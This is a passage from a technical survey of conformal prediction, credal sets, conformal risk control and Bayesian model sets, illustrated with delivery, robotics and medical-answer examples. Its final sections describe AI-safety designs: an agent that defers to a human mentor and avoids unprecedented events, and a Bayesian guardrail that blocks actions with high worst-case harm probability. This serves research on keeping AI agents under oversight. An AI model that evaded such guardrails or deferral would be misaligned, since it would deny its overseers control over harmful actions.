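3. Set the threshold q from these distances in the usual way.
4. For a new case, keep every distribution within distance q of g(x).

If g(x) is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and q is 0.15, the set includes (0.5, 0.35, 0.15), at distance 0.1, and excludes (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), at distance 0.3. The usual proof applies unchanged, so if the cases are exchangeable, the set contains the new case's distribution with probability at least 1 − α.

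Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used 3,113 sentence pairs, with 500 for calibration and 500 for testing, and repeated the split ten times. They tried five scores, and average coverage was at or above the target.

The recorded distributions are only estimates, though. With 100 annotators, a share near one half has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the guarantee applies only to the recorded shares. To cover the true distribution, Javanmardi and colleagues assume that the noise changes a score by less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They then calibrate at the stricter level (α − δ)/(1 − δ), which is about 5.3% when α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and add ε to the threshold. They consider how to choose ε and δ in practice an open problem.

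In simulations where they knew the true distributions, they estimated each distribution from 1, 5, 10 or 100 draws without any correction. The sets still covered the true distribution at the target rate in almost every setting, even with a single draw. Their explanation is that noise increases the calibration distances, which makes the sets too big.

This result applies to ordinary data, with one draw per case, but it depends on a good classifier. Suppose the more likely of two labels always has a true probability of 90%, and an overconfident classifier always gives it 100%. The distance is then 0 in about 90% of calibration cases. At α = 0.15 and with plenty of data, the threshold is 0, so the set contains only the classifier's distribution, which is never the true one.

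Caprio, Stutz and Li (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, also build credal sets for cases whose labels are in doubt. They report that the label sets derived from these credal sets are smaller than classical conformal sets.

Few agents have data of this kind. Annotator shares describe how people label a sentence, not what happens after an action. To get a distribution over outcomes, an agent would have to repeat the same action in the same situation many times. It can do this in a simulator or with a batch of identical samples in a laboratory, but rarely elsewhere.

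### A calibrated ball around a world model

A robot can also produce its own distribution labels, as in LUCID, a method from *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026). LUCID uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow an action. The network works with a compressed description of the scene, called a latent state, instead of raw images.

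Before the robot acts, the world model predicts a distribution f over the next latent state. An encoder network then uses the camera image taken after the action to produce a distribution e over the state the robot has reached. The nonconformity score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of e from f, a standard measure of how badly f predicts draws from e. The steps of one run depend on each other, so Seo and Bajcsy score each calibration run by its largest divergence, much as Ren and colleagues scored whole tasks. The resulting threshold is the radius of a ball around f, which contains every distribution whose divergence from f is at most that threshold.

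If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the ball contains the encoder's distribution at every step with probability at least 1 − α. The true distribution of next states may still lie outside the ball, because it averages over every state that could have occurred, while the encoder describes only the one that did. KL balls of this type are convex, so if the encodings of all possible next images were inside the ball, their average would be too. But the guarantee allows some misses, and a rare outcome can be far enough outside the ball to move the average outside as well.

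The ball can also contain distributions over latent states that don't correspond to anything physical. Seo and Bajcsy therefore add a detector that flags unfamiliar states, using a second conformal threshold. This threshold limits how often the detector rejects familiar states, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how many impossible states the detector accepts. The robot then chooses actions that do well under the worst model that is in the ball and meets the detector's threshold.

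One experiment used a simulated car that had to avoid a circular area while random pushes moved it off course. Seo and Bajcsy knew the true dynamics, so they could work out which states were actually unsafe. They calibrated on 1,000 runs at α = 0.01 and then varied the set.

| Model set | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated radius | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Half the radius | 27.1% | 0.1% |
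| Double the radius | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| Calibrated radius, no detector | 0.0% | 75.9% |

The car misses real dangers if the radius is halved and flags danger nearly everywhere if it is doubled. The calibrated radius did well, but it depends on α, so the result shows only that α = 0.01 suited this problem.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that a second block slid onto a third. One control policy succeeded 44% of the time on its own and 73% when LUCID could override its actions. Without the detector, the success rate was zero, because the worst model could always predict an impossible fall. On a real arm serving a fried egg from a spatula, LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13% when it overrode unsafe actions. When it instead chose among a policy's proposed actions, the success rate rose from 35% to 70%, with 20 trials per method.

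These are good results for a robot, but they don't test how often the set contains the true model. The worst-case search enforces both constraints through penalties, so it can leave the set if the gain is large enough. Seo and Bajcsy also point out that the search pushes imagined futures away from the calibration data, which may weaken the guarantee, and that it can't recover outcomes the world model never learned to represent.

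### Conformal p-values as limits on probability

Ordinary outcome data also yield a set of models, with a weaker guarantee. Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, turn the conformal p-values from the first section into upper limits on probability. The upper probability of an event is the largest p-value among its outcomes. At least one outcome must have a p-value of 1, because the upper probability that some outcome occurs must be 1. The credal set contains every distribution that satisfies these limits.

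Suppose that of 99 comparable deliveries, 80 arrived on time, 17 were late and 2 never arrived, and that the score rises with severity. The p-values are 1 for on time, (19 + 1)/100 = 0.20 for late and (2 + 1)/100 = 0.03 for lost. The credal set therefore contains every distribution that gives "lost" at most 3% and "late or lost" at most 20%. If the payoffs are 10, −5 and −100, the worst distribution in the set has an expected payoff of

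0.80 × 10 − 0.17 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 4.15.

Declining the job pays 0, so an agent that follows the unanimity rule over this credal set accepts the job. With the conformal outcome set at α = 0.1, which is {on time, late}, the same agent declines because being late loses money.

Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, show that a distribution belongs to the credal set exactly when, for every α, it gives the conformal set at level α a probability of at least 1 − α. They also show that the conformal set at level α is the smallest set of outcomes to which every distribution in the credal set gives a probability of at least 1 − α. The credal set thus combines the conformal sets for all values of α, which is why an agent can use it to weigh a likely gain against an unlikely loss.

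What Cella and Martin prove about it is a property they call strong validity. For any event A chosen in advance,

P(the upper probability of A is at most α, and A happens) ≤ α.

If an event A has an upper probability of at most α and then happens, the outcome that occurred has a p-value of at most α. The conformal set at level α therefore does not contain that outcome, which happens with probability at most α. So an agent that acts only when the upper probability of a loss is at most 5% will act and lose in at most 5% of all cases.

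Cella and Martin argue that no single predictive distribution can have this property unless it uses knowledge of the truth. They also show that a flexible Bayesian model can fail to achieve even ordinary coverage. When they gave the model 20 observations from a distribution with very heavy tails, its 90% intervals contained only 73% of new observations.

Strong validity concerns outcomes, averaged over possible datasets. It doesn't guarantee that the credal set contains the true data-generating process, although Caprio and colleagues conclude that it does. For the agent's dataset, the credal set contains the true distribution only if every conformal set has at least its nominal coverage. With 99 calibration cases, the conformal set at α = 0.1 has less than 90% coverage for about 46% of datasets, and the sets at all other levels must also reach their nominal coverage.

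The exact probability is easy to find when the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the score is continuous and fixed in advance. Let V_j be the true probability that a new score exceeds the j-th largest calibration score.

1. V₁, …, V_n behave like n random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted from smallest to largest. The true distribution belongs to the credal set exactly when V_j ≤ j/(n + 1) for every j.
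2. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal cells. The condition now requires the first j cells to contain at least j of the numbers, for every j from 1 to n.
3. Join the ends of the interval to make a circle. However the numbers fall, exactly one of the n + 1 possible starting cells satisfies the condition, and each is equally likely to be the real start.

The true distribution is therefore in the set with probability 1/(n + 1), or 1% for n = 99. More data lowers this probability because it adds levels that must all hold, although the true distribution also gets closer to the set. In the delivery example, only two limits matter, so the chance is much higher than 1%, but no theorem guarantees that it is 90%.

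An agent can repair the set by adding √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to every p-value, which raises all the limits. If the cases are independent draws, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees that the new set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. With n = 99 and δ = 0.1, this adds about 0.108, though a bound designed for just three outcomes would be tighter. The limit on lost parcels rises from 3% to about 14%, the worst expected payoff falls from 4.15 to about −7.7, and the agent declines the job. Its earlier decision to accept relied on limits that the true distribution could easily exceed.

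### A hidden distribution behind each case

The repaired set covers one distribution that all cases share. Yet two patients with identical records may respond differently to a drug because nobody recorded which subtype of the disease they have. More data on such patients reveals the average response ever more precisely and leaves the doctor just as unsure about the next patient. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Conformal-DRO*, therefore give each case its own hidden distribution and build a set that contains the next one. (DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation, which means choosing the action with the best worst-case expected result over a set of distributions.)

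The construction assumes that the pairs of situation and hidden distribution are exchangeable and that each outcome is drawn independently from its own hidden distribution. Beyond these assumptions, it needs only an ordinary conformal set.

1. Build a conformal set C with a miscoverage level γ smaller than α.
2. Call the probability that a distribution puts outside C its leakage. The leakage of the hidden distribution is the probability that C misses the outcome in that case, so its average over cases is the overall miss rate: E[leakage] = P(Y ∉ C) ≤ γ.
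3. Apply Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and has an average of at most γ, it exceeds γ/α with probability at most α.
4. Keep every distribution with leakage of at most γ/α. The set contains the hidden distribution with probability at least 1 − α.

With γ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the expected probability outside C is at most 0.01. So with probability at least 0.9, the true distribution puts at most 0.1 outside C.

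Markov's inequality holds however leakage varies between cases, so the result is general but often loose. If one case in ten leaks 10% and the others leak nothing, the average is 1% and the bound is exact. If every case leaks 1%, the set allows for ten times as much leakage as necessary.

Let r = γ/α. The worst expected payoff of an action is (1 − r) times its worst payoff inside C plus r times its worst payoff outside, if the outside payoff is worse. Wang and Dobriban's formula has the same form but requires coverage in every situation. Zhang and Zhu need only average coverage, but in return they put more weight on the worst payoff outside C. In the earlier disaster example, the limit of 6/106 that applied to α in Wang and Dobriban's rule now applies to r. With α = 0.1, the agent therefore proceeds only if γ is below about 0.57%. That takes at least 176 calibration cases, and the larger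 conformal set must still exclude the disaster.

Several conformal sets give finer control than one. Zhang and Zhu penalise an outcome by 1/γ for each set C_γ that excludes it, multiply the penalties by weights chosen beforehand, and keep every distribution whose expected penalty is at most 1/α. With γ = 0.01 and γ = 0.02, equal weights and α = 0.1, an outcome between the two sets has a penalty of 25, an outcome outside both has 75, and the expected penalty can be at most 10. A distribution can put up to 40% of its probability between the sets, or up to about 13% outside both, if the rest is inside both. Finding the worst distribution takes only a small linear programme, because that distribution never needs to put probability in more than two of the regions the sets define. If losses outside all the sets have no limit, the worst expected loss can be infinite, and far-fetched outcomes again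 stop the agent from acting.

With probability at least 1 − α, the expected loss of the chosen action is also no higher than its worst expected loss over the models in the set. This holds however the agent chooses, because the set does not depend on the action, but it requires that the action not influence the outcome. If the action does influence the outcome, the agent faces the circularity that Zheng and Jin dealt with for outcome sets.

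Zhang and Zhu tested the method on a shop that orders two products with limited capacity while a hidden event affects demand. The coverage target was 80%. They gave both rival methods the exact average distribution of demand, which a real shop would have to estimate. Regret is the extra cost compared with the best decision.

| Method | Regret | Hidden distribution covered | Cost bound held |
|---|---|---|---|
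| Optimise for the average distribution | 0.848 | no set | 80.4% |
| Worst case near the average distribution | 0.853 | 34.5% | 84.9% |
| Conformal-DRO, one set | 1.616 | 92.7% | 100% |
| Conformal-DRO, eight sets | 1.319 | 94.5% | 100% |

Conformal-DRO covered the hidden distribution far more often than the target required, as expected from Markov's inequality. Its regret was about 55% higher than the rivals', even with eight sets. The rivals' cost bounds also held at least 80% of the time, although one rival covered the hidden distribution only about a third of the time and the other had no set. An agent that cares only about its cost bound would have done better with a rival here, but would have had no guarantee beforehand.

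### Testing a list of models

An agent that can write down its candidate models in full can test each of them against the data. The statistician George Barnard proposed this kind of Monte Carlo test in 1963, and Julian Besag and Peter Clifford extended it in 1989 to models that are hard to simulate directly. For each model on the list:

1. Simulate B datasets from the model, each the same size as the real one.
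2. Score the real dataset and the simulated ones with the same function, which should be large when the data fit the model badly.
3. Drop the model if (k + 1)/(B + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of simulated scores at least as large as the real one.

If the model is true, the real dataset is one more draw from it, so the real dataset's score is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores. The agent therefore drops the true model with probability at most α. This is the conformal argument applied to whole datasets instead of individual cases. The bound holds for a list of any length, because only one model on the list is true and the guarantee covers only that model.

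Suppose 12 of 50 deliveries were late, and the agent's list has three models, with late rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The score is the distance between the number of late deliveries and the model's average prediction. Under the 10% model, about 0.3% of simulated datasets are at least as far off as the real one, so with 99 simulations and α = 0.1 the agent almost always drops that model. It keeps the 20% and 30% models, for which the shares are about 60% and 44%.

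This is the only method in this section that doesn't require the cases inside a dataset to be exchangeable. A model can include worsening traffic, or an agent that repeats action A after a good result and switches to B after a bad one, as long as the simulation includes them too.

The guarantee holds only if the true model is on the list. If the true late rate is 15%, there is no guarantee about which of the three models will survive. If the agent drops all three, it at least learns that the list is wrong, and it should then keep the status quo. A finer grid of late rates helps, unless lateness depends on something that no model on the list includes. Longer lists also take more computing. A related method by Zheng, Zhou and Zhu uses conformal guarantees to recover a set of parameters for a known type of model, but Zhang and Zhu note that it can require a search through every candidate.

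A test on past data also can't remove a model that differs from the truth only in the future. For example, a copy of the best model on the list could add the prediction that the next action will cause a disaster. The copy assigns the same probabilities as the original to everything observed so far, so it passes the test as often, and under the unanimity rule it blocks the action however much data the agent collects. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by assuming exchangeability, which implies that the next case resembles the old ones. Without that assumption, an agent has to leave the model off the list or give it a low prior probability, which Bayesian methods that keep models by posterior weight can do.

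## Controlling expected loss instead of coverage

Coverage counts all misses equally. A set of delivery times misses whether the parcel arrives one minute after the set's upper limit or never arrives. An agent that wants to avoid harm may prefer to limit the expected harm rather than how often the set misses. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended conformal prediction to do this.

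### The rule and its proof

The method needs a setting λ that makes the agent more cautious as it grows, such as the width of an interval or the confidence required before acting. Each case i has a loss L_i(λ), the harm that results in that case at setting λ. The cases must be exchangeable, and the losses must meet three conditions:

- The loss never rises as λ grows. (It must also be right-continuous, a technical condition.)
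- The loss never exceeds a known bound B.
- At the most cautious setting, the loss is at most α in every case.

In this section α is the tolerated expected loss, in the same units as the loss itself. The user chooses the smallest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) × (average calibration loss at λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

or the most cautious setting if no λ passes. The second term charges the new case with the largest possible loss. Multiplying through by n + 1 gives a version that is easier to use: the calibration losses may add up to at most (n + 1)α − B.

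The method guarantees that the expected loss in the new case is at most α. The proof compares the chosen setting with one that nobody can compute.

1. Let λ* be the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases, including the new one, is at most α.
2. The new case's loss is at most B, so any setting that passes the user's test also passes the test for λ*. The user's setting is therefore at least as cautious as λ*.
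3. Losses never rise with caution, so the new case's loss at the user's setting is no larger than its loss at λ*.
4. λ* does not depend on the order of the cases. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ* is their average loss, which is at most α.

With n = 99, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the calibration losses can total at most 100 × 0.1 − 1 = 9, an average of 9/99, or about 0.091. If the loss is 1 when a set misses the outcome and 0 when it doesn't, and λ is the threshold on the nonconformity score, then at most nine sets can miss, and the smallest threshold that achieves this is the 90th smallest score. This is the threshold from the first section, so split conformal prediction is the special case with a 0–1 loss.

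Other losses can count a partial miss as less serious than a total one. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used a neural network to mark the pixels of an image that might belong to a gut polyp, and defined the loss as the share of the polyp's pixels left unmarked. A 90% coverage guarantee would require the marked region to contain the whole polyp in nine images out of ten. They required only that the region miss at most 10% of the polyp's pixels on average. With 1,000 calibration images, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%.

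The rule usually keeps the expected loss slightly below the target α. If the cases are independent draws and the losses are nonnegative and vary smoothly enough, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), so the gap is small when n is large. The gap can matter when there is little data. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) gives a rule that can reduce it when the family of losses is known. The new rule keeps the guarantee and is never more conservative than the original. In a test on an image classifier that gives broader answers when it is less certain, with 50 calibration images and a target of 15%, the new rule raised the average loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and shrank the average set from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

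### Sizing a set by the harm it lets through

An agent can use λ to index a nested family of outcome sets. Suppose a courier firm has 999 past deliveries, of which 170 were late at a cost of 5 each and 5 were lost at a cost of 100 each. The loss for a delivery is the cost of its outcome if the set leaves that outcome out, and zero otherwise. The firm tolerates an expected loss of 1, so the calibration losses can total at most 1,000 − 100 = 900.

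| Set | Total cost of omitted outcomes |
|---|---|
| On time | 1,350 |
| On time, late | 500 |
| On time, late, lost | 0 |

The rule picks the second set. If a lost parcel costs 200, the allowance falls to 800 and the second set's total rises to 1,000, so the rule picks the third set. A conformal set with 90% coverage would leave out "lost" in both cases.

λ can also control the decision directly. Suppose the courier program accepts a job only if the predicted time plus a safety margin λ is at most 50 minutes. The loss is the number of minutes past 50 if the program accepts, capped at 60, and zero if it declines. Widening the margin can only turn acceptances into refusals, so the loss never rises. With 99 past jobs and a tolerated average of 2 minutes, the jobs that the program would have accepted may have run at most 200 − 60 = 140 minutes late in total. The firm uses the smallest margin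 that meets this limit. This is still the unanimity rule over an interval of delivery times, but the interval is now just wide enough to keep the average harm down, however often it contains the true time.

The guarantee covers only what the loss function records. A parcel that arrives six hours late counts as 60 minutes late because of the cap. The average also includes declined jobs, which count as zero minutes late, so if the program accepts one job in ten, an average of 2 minutes per job allows an average of 20 minutes per accepted job. The guarantee also assumes that the firm knows how each past job would have gone if accepted, and that customers don't change what they send in response to the new rule (a performative shift).

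### Rare and severe losses

Suppose the worst possible loss is 1,000 and the tolerated expected loss is 1. With n calibration cases, the rule requires 1,000/(n + 1) ≤ 1 even if none of them had any loss, so the agent needs at least 999 cases. With fewer, it has to use the most cautious setting, which usually means never acting. A setting that would have allowed one loss of 1,000 in the calibration data passes only if there are at least 1,999 cases.

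Coverage at α = 0.001 requires the same amount of data, because only the ratio of B to α matters. Switching from coverage to expected loss lets an agent treat a lost parcel as worse than a late one, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases needed to rule out a disaster.

The designer also has to know B. Suppose they set it to 1,000, but one case in 10,000 brings a loss of a million. Acting then has an expected loss of at least 100, but there is a 90% chance that none of 999 calibration cases includes such a loss.

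An agent with little data can still act when the stakes are low. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) allows the bound on the loss to depend on the setting λ. If λ limits the value of the parcels the program accepts, and a setting rules out losses above 50, then 49 cases without a loss are enough for that setting.

Expected loss may be the wrong thing to limit. A loss of 1 in every case and a loss of 1,000 in one case in a thousand have the same expected value, but many people would much rather avoid the second. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. For the worst tenth, CVaR is 1 in the first example and 10 in the second.

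Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether their approach could control CVaR, and Yeh and colleagues showed that it can. For the worst tenth, the user fixes a level t in advance, replaces each loss L with t + 10 × max(L − t, 0), and applies the same rule. The new losses still never rise as the agent becomes more cautious, and their expected value is never below the CVaR, so keeping that expected value under a limit keeps the CVaR under it too. But the largest possible loss is now about ten times as big. To keep the CVaR of the worst tenth at or below 1 when B is 1,000, the agent needs at least 9,999 cases, even if none of them went wrong. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that controlling tail risk is difficult because the events that define it are the ones people observe least often.

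### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

Like marginal coverage, the expected loss in conformal risk control is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases. Suppose the limit on expected loss is 1, and an agent can either wait, which causes no loss, or act, which causes a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.002. Acting therefore has an expected loss of 2. But 999 calibration cases have about a 14% chance of including no such loss, in which case the agent acts. The guarantee still holds because the agent waits after the other 86% of calibration sets, so the overall average is about 0.27. An agent that draws one of the 14% still has an expected loss of twice the limit.

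*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure in which the user chooses a loss limit α and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the setting the procedure selects has a true expected loss of at most α. To select it, the procedure tests, for each setting, the hypothesis that the expected loss exceeds α.

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
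2. For each one, compute a p-value for the hypothesis that its expected loss exceeds α.
3. Keep the settings whose p-values are small enough, after correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction, due to Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of settings. Another is to test the settings in an order fixed beforehand, such as from safest to riskiest, using the full δ each time and stopping at the first failure.

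With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that remains is safe, so the user can use the same data to pick the one that works best. The losses don't have to fall as λ grows, but the calibration cases must be independent draws from one distribution, not just exchangeable.

This guarantee takes more data. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the p-value that Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend equals (1 − α)ⁿ when none of the n calibration cases has a loss. If losses can reach 1,000 and the limit on expected loss is 1, then α = 0.001. With δ = 0.1, a single test needs 2,302 cases without a loss, compared with 999 for conformal risk control. Testing 100 settings with Bonferroni's correction raises the number to 6,905.

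### When more caution can raise the loss

Step 3 of the proof fails if a more cautious setting can increase the loss. Suppose there are 10,000 settings that each cause a loss of 1 in half of all cases, independently of one another, and one further setting that never causes a loss. With nine calibration cases and α = 0.1, a setting passes only if it caused no loss in any of the nine. Each of the 10,000 has a 1 in 512 chance of passing, so some almost certainly will, and the rule picks one of them. Its expected loss in the new case is 0.5, five times the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotonicity the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B.

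Real agents face this problem when they choose among several actions. With a small set of plausible outcomes, the courier program might send a van. A larger set might include a road closure that rules out the van, so the program sends a bicycle, which turns out to be slower that day.

An agent may want to limit its error rate among only the cases in which it acts, so that abstentions don't lower the average. It can do this with a loss of 1 for acting wrongly, 0 for acting correctly and α for abstaining, because the expected loss is at or below α exactly when the error rate among actions is at or below α. This loss can also increase when the threshold gets stricter, since a correct action can become an abstention, which raises the loss from 0 to α.

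One fix is to replace each case's loss at λ with its highest loss at λ or any more cautious setting. The new loss never rises with caution, so the original theorem applies, but this loss can greatly overstate the harm. Two papers from 2026 instead rely on stability, which means that a single case has little influence on the chosen setting.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) compares the user's algorithm with a reference algorithm that sees all n + 1 cases. For each case, the user's algorithm chooses a setting from the other n cases and incurs a loss on the one left out. The algorithm is β-stable if the expected average of these losses exceeds the reference algorithm's by at most β. By exchangeability, the new case is like any other omitted case, so if the reference algorithm keeps the expected loss at or below α − β, the user's algorithm keeps it at or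 below α. When losses never rise as the setting becomes more cautious, β is zero and the result reduces to the original theorem.

In practice, the user has to estimate β. Angelopoulos does this by resampling the calibration data, but the method has no proven finite-sample guarantee. He tested it on an image classifier that abstains when its confidence is low, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimate of β was 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test was much more conservative, and its results varied more.

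In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) change the search. Their generalized conformal risk control starts at the safest setting and moves towards riskier ones, stopping before the first that fails the usual test. In the example with 10,000 settings, it would almost always stop at the safe one, because the setting next to it passes only 1 time in 512.

This search does not guarantee the limit by itself. Their Theorem 4.2 adds two conditions: changing λ by some amount changes any loss by at most K times that amount, and replacing one calibration case with another moves the chosen λ by at most ε on average. The expected loss is then at most α + Kε. (The paper's main method applies a similar search to a bound on how far a new policy's action probabilities may depart from those of a safe one.)

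An agent that can't establish stability can instead use Learn then Test or the method described in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026). The latter gives a finite-sample guarantee over a grid of settings, but typically needs a larger correction.

### Filtering medical answers

Prinster and colleagues tested their search on MedLFQA, which combines several collections of medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered the questions, GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked each claim against a reference answer. The filter keeps the claims whose confidence score reaches a threshold. The loss is the share of kept claims that are false, or zero if the filter keeps none.

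Raising the confidence threshold can increase this loss, the share of kept claims that are false. For example, an answer might contain one false claim with confidence 0.9 and three true claims with confidence 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all four, so the loss is 25%, but raising the threshold to 0.85 keeps only the false claim, and the loss becomes 100%. If the user makes the loss monotone, so that it never increases with the threshold, this answer has a loss of 100% at every threshold up to 0.9. A few such answers can force the filter to discard many true claims.

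Prinster and colleagues compared three methods at targets from 0.5% to 10%, using 70% of the data for calibration and averaging over 25 random splits. Their search kept the false share at or below every target. It also retained at least as many true claims as Learn then Test and the method with monotone losses, and often many more. It improves on the monotone-loss method because it averages over answers before finding the worst setting, so a threshold's bad result on one answer can be offset by its good result on another.

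In this case, the experiment is better evidence for the method than the theorem. The share of false claims jumps whenever a claim drops out, so K can be very large on a fine grid of thresholds. The bound α + Kε may then be too loose to be useful.

The results also depend on which claims count as false. GPT-3.5-Turbo made that judgement, so the measured error rate includes its mistakes. Every false claim within an answer has the same weight, whether it concerns a fatal dose or the year a drug came on the market. A user who cares more about the dose can assign a larger loss to false claims about it, but this raises B, so the same limit requires more checked answers.

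## The Bayesian alternative: models kept by posterior weight

A Bayesian agent can give a far-fetched model, like the one at the end of the last section, little weight from the start. It assigns each model a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and updates these weights as observations come in. Its plausible set consists of the models whose updated weight, called the posterior weight, is high enough.

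The Bayesian approach needs no calibration data and doesn't assume exchangeability. Each model gives the probability of the next observation given everything that has happened so far, including the agent's actions. A model can therefore describe customers who respond to the agent's choices.

### Why the true model keeps its weight

Suppose the true model is on the agent's list with prior weight w. After each observation z, Bayes' rule multiplies the true model's weight by p(z)/m(z), where p(z) is the probability of z under the true model and m(z) is the weighted average of its probabilities under all the models. Let W be the inverse of the true model's weight. Each observation then multiplies W by m(z)/p(z).

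1. The true model generates the data, so z occurs with probability p(z). The expected new value of W is the sum of p(z) × W × m(z)/p(z) over every z that can occur, which is W times the sum of m(z).
2. The m(z) add up to at most 1, so the expected new value is at most W. A quantity that is never negative and never rises in expectation is a nonnegative supermartingale.
3. Ville's inequality limits how high such a quantity can climb. The probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.
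4. W starts at 1/w. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight never falls below δw.

As an example of steps 1 and 2, suppose the true model gives a late delivery a probability of 20%, the only other model gives it 50%, and both have weight 0.5. W starts at 2. It rises to 3.5 if the delivery is late and falls to 1.625 if it is on time, so its expected value is still 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 1.625 = 2. Step 3 follows the same reasoning as for a share price that never rises in expectation. The price can't have more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, because buying the share and selling it at that point would then make money on average.

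The argument holds whatever the agent chooses, because every model takes the action as given and predicts only what follows. Choosing an action therefore does not by itself change any weight. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use the bound in this form for every policy that picks actions based on the recorded history. The bound still holds if the courier program switches from local jobs to cross-town ones, the change that ruined its conformal coverage in the first section.

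If w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the threshold δw is 0.0005. An agent that keeps every model with at least this weight has at least a 95% chance of never dropping the true one. But up to 2,000 models could meet the threshold at once, and under the unanimity rule each of them has a veto.

The threshold can't be much higher in general. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two models whose predictions differ only for the first observation. The true model gives some event a 5% chance, and the other model gives it a 100% chance. If the event happens, the true model's weight drops from 0.01 to about 0.0005 and never recovers, because the two models make the same predictions afterwards.

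More data usually removes some of the vetoes. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and no two models are identical, the true model's weight approaches 1. Without that assumption, Cohen and Hutter prove that the models with most of the weight come to predict correctly what happens under the policy the agent follows. They can still disagree about actions the agent never takes, so far-fetched models can keep blocking those actions.

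### Two ways to choose the set

Cohen and Hutter rank the models by posterior weight and keep the highest-ranked ones until their total weight exceeds a chosen fraction β. The set is guaranteed to contain the true model if that model's weight is above 1 − β. In the example above, this guarantee requires β to be just over 0.9995, so a set with 95% of the weight is far too small.

Bengio and colleagues keep a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. In this rule, α is a cut-off for weights, not a miscoverage level. With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and α = 0.1, the first three models stay. The fourth is dropped because 0.05 is less than a tenth of the total weight, 1. If α is below δw, the set contains the true model at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The set always includes the top model, so it is never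 empty, and it has at most 1/α members.

The two rules differ most when the posterior weight is spread over many models. If 10,000 models have equal weight, Cohen and Hutter's rule keeps 9,996 of them at β = 0.9995, while Bengio and colleagues' rule keeps 2,000 at α = 0.0005. The second rule has to break ties arbitrarily, so it drops 8,000 models that are just as likely as the ones it keeps.

### An agent that respects precedent

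Cohen and Hutter's agent applies the max-min rule to its set, comparing policies by their expected long-run reward. Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can also defer to a mentor, such as a human. To decide when to defer, it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their posterior weights, then computes the expected reward from letting the mentor act. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero.

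If the priors include both the true world and the mentor's real policy, then in the limit of infinite time the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite-time bounds on reward for environments this general, in which one mistake can be irreversible.

Their safety result holds from the first step. Take any event E that has not yet happened, such as a fire at the depot. Among the agent's models is a copy of the true one in which E reduces all later rewards to zero. The copy makes the same predictions as the original until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. As long as the copy is in the set, any plan that causes E has a worst-case reward of zero, and the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

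(1 − β)/w_E,

where w_E is the copy's prior weight. This copy is the same kind of model that blocked an action indefinitely in the last section, and here it provides the protection. Nobody has to define "disaster" in advance or tell the agent which events to fear.

The protection requires extreme values of β. If w_E is 0.00001, keeping the risk below 5% requires a β of 0.9999995. The set also can't distinguish a harmful new event from a harmless one, so the agent may treat the first delivery to a new street like the first fire. The prior determines which new events the agent avoids, because an event is blocked only if its copy has enough weight.

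The argument also assumes a collection of models rich enough to include, for every event in some class, the copy in which that event is ruinous. Cohen and Hutter call the agent an idealisation because nobody can compute the posterior over such a collection.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues use their set as a guardrail on an agent that chooses its actions by other means. For each proposed action, the guardrail finds the highest probability of harm under any model in the set and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit C. As long as the set contains the true model, this highest probability is at least as large as the true probability of harm.

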